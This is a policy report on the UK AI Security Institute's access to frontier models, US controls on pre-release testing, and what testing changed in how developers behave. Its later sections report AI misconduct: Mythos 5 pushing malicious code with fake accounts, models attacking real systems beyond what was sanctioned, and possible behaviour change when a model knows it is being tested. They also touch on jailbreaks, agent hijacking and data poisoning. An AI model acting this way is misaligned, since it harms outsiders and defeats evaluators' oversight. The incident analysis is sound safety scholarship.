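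The memorandum that the UK government signed with OpenAI in July 2025 shows how little such a document can require. The two sides "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks, and this "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards. The section on technical information does not commit OpenAI to supplying any particular model or meeting any deadline. The memorandum is voluntary, although it allows for separate agreements that are legally binding.

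These arrangements still make the next test quicker to organise, because named contacts and security procedures are already in place. That reduces the burden that developers complained about in 2024. A company that has publicly announced a partnership will also find a refusal more awkward to explain. But a non-binding memorandum gives AISI no legal remedy if a developer decides that a launch cannot wait.

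More pledges followed in December 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the text was drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States.

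### How access varies between developers

The table covers tests by AISI only. Its gaps may partly reflect AISI's habit of leaving some results unpublished.

| Developer | Models AISI tested before general release | Known gaps | Arrangement with the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra | Gemini 2.5 Pro, shared only after release | Research memorandum |
| OpenAI | o1, GPT-5, GPT-6.2 Astra | No early access by spring 2024, according to Politico | Non-binding memorandum |
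| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a version of Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview | Claude 3, Mythos 5.1 | Agreement; AISI calls their security work voluntary |
| Meta | None publicly known | No early access by spring 2024, according to Politico | None publicly known |
| xAI | None publicly known | No safety report for Grok 4 by late August 2025 | None publicly known |
| Chinese developers | None publicly known | AISI tests their open-weight models after release | None publicly known |

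A London headquarters does not guarantee access. Google DeepMind, which is based there, was the most cooperative developer in early 2024 but the subject of the best-known dispute a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly gave no early access at first, later supplied some of their most capable models. Their cooperation also depends on the US government, although the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI lasted only until October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

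Meta and xAI have had little scrutiny from AISI and have dealt with outside testers mainly on other terms. In December 2026, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were among the companies that agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). This could bring outside scrutiny to both companies, but a company that hires its own auditor has more influence over the work than one facing a public body with a right of entry.

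AISI can test Chinese open-weight models without their developers' goodwill, but it would lose this independence if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

### Whether dependence softens AISI's findings

A tester that relies on a developer's goodwill may not see the next model if it criticises the developer loudly. Staying quiet keeps its access, but customers and legislators then learn little from its work. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, acknowledged the pressure in 2025, telling TIME that "We want to preserve our relationships with labs" and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Ministers have a similar reason for restraint because they want these companies to invest in Britain.

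Some evidence supports the charge that this dependence leads AISI to soften its findings. TIME found that AISI often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. These reasons are legitimate, but outsiders cannot check how often they apply. The government was also gentle with Google. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the company had complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected all signatories to keep their commitments and that AISI was in discussions with all major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

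What AISI publishes about named companies may also affect whether developers give it access. Its reports on the hacking capabilities of Mythos Preview and the Astra models identify the developer, but a company can tolerate a finding that its product is extremely capable. Evidence of weak safeguards is more damaging, and the 2025 Trends Report did not show whose were weakest. In 2024, however, AISI and its American counterpart reported that testers could "routinely" get round the safeguards of a named version of Claude.

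Events in 2026 give more reason to doubt the charge. On 4 August, AISI published its report on the hacking exercise in which agents had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic investigated its model Mythos 5 and published the results in October alongside a second AISI report. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This is imperfect evidence of AISI's independence, since AISI was also disclosing its own failure and could hardly have kept quiet about harm to outsiders.

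AISI had more freedom to stay silent about GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it reported that the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. No real organisation had been harmed, so AISI was under no obvious pressure to publish. OpenAI still gave AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release six weeks later.

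Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does cite external testing by METR, an American research group. The release came four weeks after AISI's critical report, but there is no evidence that the decision not to submit the model was retaliation. Anthropic had initially limited the model to American organisations and was coordinating wider access with the US government.

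AISI's dependence on developers may affect the timing of its reports more than their content. Its September report on GPT-6 Astra appeared more than three weeks after the model's release, and its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network came two weeks after that model's launch. Writing up a complicated test takes time, and a developer can reasonably expect testers not to reveal an unannounced product. Still, criticism published after launch does the company less harm, and customers cannot use it when they first decide whether to adopt the model.

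AISI does not appear to have said publicly whether developers can only check a draft report for errors and trade secrets, or can also delay or block its publication. A non-disclosure agreement could give a company any of these rights. AISI could publish its standard terms without revealing anything about a model, and readers would then know whether a missing report could reflect a developer's objection rather than AISI's own judgement.

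## How the US government controls access to American models

A foreign body that wants to test an American model before release needs the consent of both the developer and the US government. The developer controls the model and can refuse. The government may have no formal role in the test, but it can penalize the developer for cooperating. The Commerce Department showed it had such power in June 2026, when it placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. CAISI has an easier task than AISI because it is part of the US government.

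The need for the US government's consent was easy to overlook until 2026, because American officials encouraged AISI's work. They have since built their own system for seeing new models first. No part of it is clearly required by law, but the pressure on developers to take part has grown.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Status in law | Pressure behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024), then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Voluntary | Mostly reputation in 2024; talk of compulsory clearance by May 2026 |
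| Executive order (2 June 2026) | The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count | Voluntary for developers | Agencies keep their other powers, including export controls |
| Cyber-testing framework (August 2026) | Several government offices | Voluntary | Officials had already limited the release of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
| Joint commitment with developers (29 September 2026) | Auditors that the companies choose | "Morally binding", with no stated penalty | The president's personal backing and the prospect of a federal law |
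| Super Intelligence Force's statement on incidents (9 October 2026) | Nobody; developers report on themselves | Unclear | A White House that had already intervened in releases |

### Agreements with CAISI

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies agreed to a framework for giving it major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart, AISI, to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

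In May 2026 CAISI made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and staff from across the government can join the tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, whereas AISI's staff were still keeping secret material out of the models in early 2025.

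The new agreements were voluntary too, but the companies had more reason to sign. Axios noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that Commerce announced them a day after reports that the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models. A developer that declined to sign might have strengthened the case for making such tests compulsory.

### The June order

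President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that gave agencies 60 days to design a process for reviewing the most capable models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concentrates on hacking. The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA lead the work. CAISI, AISI's closest American partner, does not control the process, since its parent, NIST, is only among those the lead agencies consult.

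A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with these partners, so the public launch could be later still. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before a model's release.

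Officials and companies had fought over these terms. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some people involved also wanted mandatory testing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, with securing the shorter period and the voluntary status.

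The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. The White House stressed this point in its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still restrict exports of a model whose developer declined to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the scheme "voluntary in form". That is about right, because a company could lawfully refuse a review but would still need the goodwill of a government that could hurt it in other ways.

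### Who received new models in mid-2026

The administration began to influence releases before the voluntary process existed. In late June, OpenAI received a request from two parts of the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the office that advises on science and technology. They wanted the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

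The reason was the model's hacking ability. Both OpenAI and the administration thought it was "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos, according to a source in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed to the limit, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped to launch more widely a couple of weeks later. Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' source.

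OpenAI confirmed the restriction on 26 June. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In a briefing that day, OpenAI's executives pointed out that the framework promised in the June order did not yet exist. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* describes an interim period in which working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

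By July the government was reportedly also deciding which organisations could have early access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak gave selected companies and agencies each developer's strongest cyber models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The companies had chosen the members themselves, but two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration now dictated who got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both partner lists needed government approval.

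The White House denied this, and an official told CNBC that it did not approve private companies' releases. According to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful*, the official also insisted that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

The denial is plausible as a statement of law. The June order created no licence, and OpenAI could in principle have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone. The denial is less convincing as a description of what happened, because officials had asked OpenAI to change the scope of the release. Anthropic also spoke of a release that the administration had approved. Both companies had seen the Commerce Department act against Anthropic about two weeks earlier, so neither could treat a government request as an ordinary suggestion.

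The government also had a good reason to intervene. A model that finds unknown weaknesses in widely used software helps whoever gets it first, so giving defenders early access lets them repair some of those weaknesses before criminals can use the model. In mid-July the administration launched a group that brings AI developers together with hospitals, banks and other essential services to share what the models find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). But controlling early access also lets the government decide which foreign organisations have to wait.

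### A framework that allies could not read

A White House official announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement came several weeks after AI agents broke into real companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration would not reveal the contents of the final version. The threshold for covering a model is classified.

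Some details came from people who had attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a framework that covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that defines neither clearly. Officials from several offices join the review. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it.

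Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they planned to release. This makes the results more likely to hold for the final product, but the review usually comes too late to influence training.

The framework exempts open models from review and does not restrict them after release. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing a model's weights. Few leading American companies would give up a valuable closed model to avoid it, but the exemption still covers the kind of release that is hardest to correct.

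The most important uncertainty for AISI was who counted as a trusted partner. Nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could qualify, and the UK did not respond when Axios asked about it for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If AISI had to wait for the Americans to finish, a full 30-day review followed by AISI's light round of one to two weeks would take up to 44 days. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to skip AISI's test, and the US government had no reason to insist on it.

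### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta's inclusion was notable because NIST had announced CAISI agreements with five developers by May, and Meta was not among them.

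The companies promised internal controls to keep their models behaving as intended and to fix problems promptly. They also agreed to work with outside auditors, who would assess those controls and check whether models "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

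Trump compared the voluntary pact to a constitution. But according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), it appears to set no penalty for breaking its promises, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the pact in many respects as a path towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

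The accord may still have some effect. The chief executives made their promises in public to a president who had recently shown he could disrupt their launches, and the accord left room for federal legislation. In December several companies agreed to a deadline for hiring their auditors. That gave outsiders something definite to check, which the September promises had mostly lacked.

Five days after the meeting, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 9 October the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. This wording is stronger than anything in the earlier arrangements, but a legal duty needs a statute or an existing regulatory power, and neither the June order nor a voluntary accord provides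 one. Even if every developer complied, the reports might not reach AISI, which has no right of its own to be told about incidents.

### The request to withhold models from AISI

AISI began to lose access before the White House's involvement became public. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it limited the model to some American organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

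A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that it had not submitted to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. It is less clear what OpenAI did, since it declined to comment to Bloomberg.

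The loss was greater for Mythos 5.1 than for the models launched on 22 September. AISI could use those models through the public interface once they were on sale, although that would not show what the models could do with their safeguards off. It could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, which was available only to the American organisations that Anthropic had selected.

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The US wanted to make sure that its own systems were safe before developers shared the models with partners, which Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. The official also said the White House had made the request "because they're American companies" and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

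The security argument has some force. If a model reveals a weakness in American networks, officials may want to fix it before more people learn how to find it. They might also reasonably have worried about AISI's security after its hacking exercise went wrong in July, although the official did not give Politico this reason.

But withholding a model from AISI did little to contain the danger once the developer had released it. Even for an unreleased model, the extra risk of giving AISI access may be small, because AISI usually tests on the developer's computers and does not receive the weights. Delay also harms security. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and a second team may find abilities that the first missed, as AISI later did with GPT-6 Astra.

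The nationality argument is about who gets access first, and it fits the June order, under which the government sees a model before other trusted partners do. But the order covers only models above a classified threshold, and outsiders cannot tell whether all the September models met it. They also cannot confirm that officials applied the same policy to every earlier model. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, before the order existed.

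AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model, but he had few other ways to contest the decision. Stan reports that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but AISI had no legal claim on the model, and its expertise did not help once the objection came from a government with its own testers. Only British ministers could raise the matter with the White House. Trump had met the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in New York on 22 September, two days before the request became public, so the request did not arise from a general breakdown in relations.

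The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, described this as a softer stance on international AI safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days, which matches the time between the first news report of the request and the report of its reversal. The wait was longer for Mythos 5.1, which was released 40 days before the news that developers could share models again.

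The reversal removed an obstacle, but it did not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to share anything. It also did not settle whether AISI counts as a trusted partner under the August framework, or whether American agencies would still go first. No publicly known written agreement prevents the White House from making the same request again. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a few days before its release, so early access resumed for at least one important model. But AISI had already missed the chance to examine Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 before launch.

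### Losing access when no firm had moved

A government can lose influence over AI companies even if they neither leave nor threaten to, a possibility that discussions of relocation usually overlook. In September, AISI lost access although OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their headquarters and staff where they were and Britain had not imposed a new duty that might have provoked them. Both companies were already based in a country whose government could ask them to stop cooperating.

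This weakens one argument for keeping British rules light. Ministers might accept voluntary testing because they fear that a legal duty would drive developers away and end AISI's access. Light rules did not protect that access in September, because the decision depended on Washington as well as on the companies. A legal duty would have given AISI a claim on the developers, but it might not have secured access either, because they would have had to choose between a British law and an American request.

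The evidence comes from one short episode and is partly ambiguous. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the White House's request became public, and it is not known when the request was first made. The company may have had its own reasons for starting with American organisations. AISI will face the same uncertainty whenever its access depends on both a developer and Washington. A developer that finds a test inconvenient can let others assume that Washington objected, and outsiders who see only that an evaluation is missing cannot tell who decided against it.

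## What testing has changed in developers' conduct

AISI's loss of access in September 2026 mattered only to the extent that its tests change what developers do. There is good evidence that developers have fixed particular flaws after government testers reported them, and fair evidence that they have strengthened safeguards. There appears to be no public record of a finding by AISI or CAISI stopping or delaying a release, or changing a training plan, though undisclosed cases may exist. Even so, this is the pattern one would expect, since a repair usually costs developers far less than a late launch.

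### Flaws that developers repaired

The clearest case involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in it. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws "useless" to an attacker because of other protections. The testers then combined them with a known hijacking technique, which corrupts the information an agent uses to decide what to do next. The combined attack took over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it fixed the problem within one business day.

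This case is better evidence than most because it gives some idea of what would have happened without the test. If OpenAI's engineers believed nobody could exploit the flaws, they had little reason to hurry. The case was also an easy one for a government tester, because nobody at OpenAI had reason to defend a flaw that let strangers take over customers' agents, and the repair took a day.

Most of the other evidence consists of totals. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (single techniques that get past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests). Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" in pre-release tests, citing the UK science department's annual report for 2025–26.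 These figures may largely describe the same flaws, so adding them would be a mistake.

Totals also depend on what the testers count. Beaumont mentions an exercise with the security company Grey Swan that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. A number that large probably counts each successful attack, and thousands of attacks can exploit the same weakness. A developer might stop all of them with one change, or block a hundred and leave the weakness in place. Neither "dozens" nor "62,000" measures how many flaws were serious or how many the developers fixed.

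### Safeguards that developers strengthened

AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025, before and around the launch of GPT-5, to strengthen the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from giving instructions for biological and other weapons. Strengthening a safeguard means changing the protection itself so that it blocks a whole class of attacks. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave AISI non-public prototypes of its safeguards, along with test models that lacked the usual protections. AISI could attack a prototype, report what got through and then attack the revised version, so OpenAI could change the design before customers depended on it.

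NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described concrete security improvements resulting from evaluations CAISI carried out with AISI. NIST's evidence was the companies' own blog posts, and the companies in turn cited the work of the two government bodies. Reports of the same improvement in a company post, a NIST announcement and a British press release may therefore all come from one account.

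AISI measured a forty-fold difference between two models' safeguards, which is independent evidence that some safeguards improved. But AISI did not attribute the difference to its own advice, and it found that safeguards vary in effectiveness between models. The improvement is also not secure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to the publications list on its website.

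System cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, should make such changes easier to trace, but a card can report what government testers found without recording what the company changed. The most specific public account of a change made before a 2026 release comes from the private tester SecureBio, which identified both the weak variant of GPT-6.2 Astra and the stronger one that replaced it. A government body could publish similar before-and-after results without revealing how to break the safeguard.

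### Releases and training plans

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest example of a testing body limiting a release, but Anthropic had already restricted the model when AISI received it. Anthropic gave access only to selected users because the model could find weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, as the law firm Wiggin explains. AISI was one of those users, so its finding that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models could only confirm the decision.

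OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the White House's request. Testers' results may have informed that request, but OpenAI acted because of the administration's power. The case therefore doesn't show what a testing body can achieve by presenting its findings to a developer.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra four days after AISI finished tests in which the model broke into AISI's hardest test network on every run. There is no public sign that the result affected the launch date. That does not mean OpenAI ignored AISI, because the testers had removed the model's cyber safeguards, and a company can reasonably release a dangerous model if its safeguards work well enough.

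A delay would be hard for outsiders to detect, because companies rarely announce launch dates far in advance and don't have to explain postponing a model they haven't announced. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that testers never delay a launch. It is somewhat stronger evidence that testers have never forced a long, public delay on a developer that objected, because employees, customers or journalists would probably have noticed.

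There is even less public evidence that testing has changed how developers train models. AISI has published research that gives them reasons to train differently. In October 2025 it reported a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in training data so that the finished model misbehaves in certain circumstances. The study suggested that the attack may be easier than researchers had believed. A year later AISI assessed removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biological models and found the method effective, though further training could undo the protection.

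These studies address decisions that a developer makes long before a release, which a test in the last week comes too late to change. A developer might respond to the studies by screening its data more carefully, but neither study's published summary describes a developer that altered a planned training run.

### What followed the Mythos 5 incident

The aftermath of the AISI hacking exercise that went wrong in July 2026 is unusually well documented. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI then investigated why the model acted this way.

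The investigators rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 through it again. They read its reasoning during the task and separately asked it what the task allowed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

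Mythos 5 often attacked even though it could give the right answer about the harm. This second finding weakens the argument that it attacked only because it sincerely believed everything was a simulation, and so might behave differently in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

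The best-documented changes after the incident were in how people run tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. OpenAI, whose models had also gone beyond the scope of the exercise, planned in response to set clearer procedures for reporting and escalating incidents in outside tests. It also planned to bring national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers together to discuss safer practice.

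It is much less clear whether the incident changed the models. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the newer models are more aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Even if the reason is training, Anthropic could have improved it on its own initiative, so better behaviour alone would not show that AISI had influenced the company.

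### Shared tools

AISI can also affect developers it has never tested, through the evaluation software it publishes. Inspect, released in April 2024, lets testers write prompts, give a model software tools, hold a conversation over several turns and have another model mark the answers. AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. It later added ControlArena, a library for experiments on limiting the harm a misbehaving model could do, and tools for running agents in sealed-off computer environments.

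In June 2026 AISI released much of the rest of its testing system as an Engineering Playbook. AISI says organisations can use the playbook's five layers as a plan for building their own evaluation platforms, or take individual parts. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use the Inspect tools. DSIT calls Inspect "an international reference point for AI evaluations" in its annual report for 2025–26.

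Shared software makes results easier to compare and check. If a company and an outside tester run the same evaluation with the same settings, a difference in their scores points to a specific cause, such as a different version of the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that making Inspect the industry standard would also lower costs for new testing firms, though this would need sustained government support.

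Inspect also gives AISI some influence that a company or foreign government can't easily withdraw. In September the White House could ask developers to keep their new models from AISI, but it couldn't recall software that testers had already downloaded. This influence is limited, because a developer that uses Inspect still chooses which tests to run, what result would worry it and whether to publish the results. The number of users therefore measures AISI's reach but is a poor guide to whether anyone has built a safer model.

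National bodies are trying to standardise methods as well as software. In July 2026 their international network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Seoul meeting that coincided with the guidance's completion. If members use similar methods, a developer may find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome finding as the product of one institute's peculiar test. But the guidance covers only how to evaluate models, not what a company should do when a model does badly.

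### Staff and advice to ministers

Researchers carry knowledge between companies and governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing leading technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. AISI's recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind know how developers work and which requests are practical. If they later return to industry, they may bring a tester's habits with them. While at AISI, they may also be reluctant to antagonise a former or future employer. Both effects are plausible, but there is little public evidence of either.

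Politicians also move from government to AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as Prime Minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. According to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee reviewing the appointment saw a risk in his past dealings with the sector because he had made numerous decisions in office that affected technology and AI companies. His knowledge of government could help Anthropic understand what public testers need, but it could equally help the company resist them.

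AISI's advice to ministers is easier to trace. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI for a time, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In April 2026 two ministers used AISI's test of Mythos Preview in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), which warned that AI models were becoming capable of hacking work that had once required rare expertise. If companies improved their defences as a result, the test reduced the harm that AI could do without changing any developer's conduct.

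AISI's advice reached developers more directly in November. Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. AISI also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham used the letter to argue for an agreement among the G20 countries. Two days earlier, he had spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis.

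A prime minister can raise a concern with the head of a company far more forcefully than a scientist can with its testing team. So far, though, the public result is a set of British principles on matters such as human control and independent verification. Burnham hopes to secure the agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the leaders' summit that November to act. AISI's advice has clearly influenced what the Prime Minister asks for, but it is too early to know whether it will change developers' conduct.

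### Best practice that AISI does not want to impose

On 12 October 2026, UK AISI set out proposals in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. AISI argued that capabilities had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The paper invites developers to help establish better practices, which could later inform formal technical standards. AISI says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

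These proposals address the part of a developer's work that AISI's tests have affected least. An agreed practice could apply while the company's staff are using an unreleased model, unlike a test just before launch, and a company could follow it without handing a model to anyone. It could also spread to countries where AISI has no access.

One sensible reason to begin without a mandate is that engineers can revise a voluntary practice faster than Parliament can revise a law. But companies may agree most readily to what they already do. High compliance would then make AISI's document look influential even though it only recorded existing conduct.

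AISI's three years of testing should make these proposals better informed than the list of voluntary practices the government issued before the Bletchley summit, but they still depend on developers choosing to act. A useful early sign that the proposals are changing conduct would be a company adopting a practice it had previously rejected, especially one that slowed its work.

### Would the developer have found the flaw anyway?

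Measuring a test's influence requires comparing what the developer did with what it would have done without the test. Suppose AISI reports a flaw on Monday and the company repairs it on Tuesday. The report protected customers a day sooner if the company's own team would have found the flaw on Wednesday, or a year sooner if nobody else would have found it for a year, but the public announcement would look the same in both cases.

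Other outsiders were testing ChatGPT Agent at the same time as government bodies. VentureBeat reports that the research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the product, found three partial vulnerabilities and criticised OpenAI's heavy reliance on one kind of monitoring. VentureBeat also credits the wider red-teaming effort with major changes to the product's design. CAISI's attack was a distinct discovery, but it is hard to say how much of the overall improvement OpenAI would have made without government help.

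Some evidence, by contrast, suggests that outside scrutiny can expose flaws a company would have missed on its own. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, a private American evaluator, Anthropic noticed a set of records it had overlooked in that search. They contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further case of similar severity.

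Anthropic's own staff made the discovery, but they did so because METR, an outsider, was going to look. Although METR is not a government body, a national body's test could also prompt a company to check something before the testers arrive. A list of the flaws AISI found would leave out any that companies found this way, so it could understate AISI's influence as well as exaggerate it.

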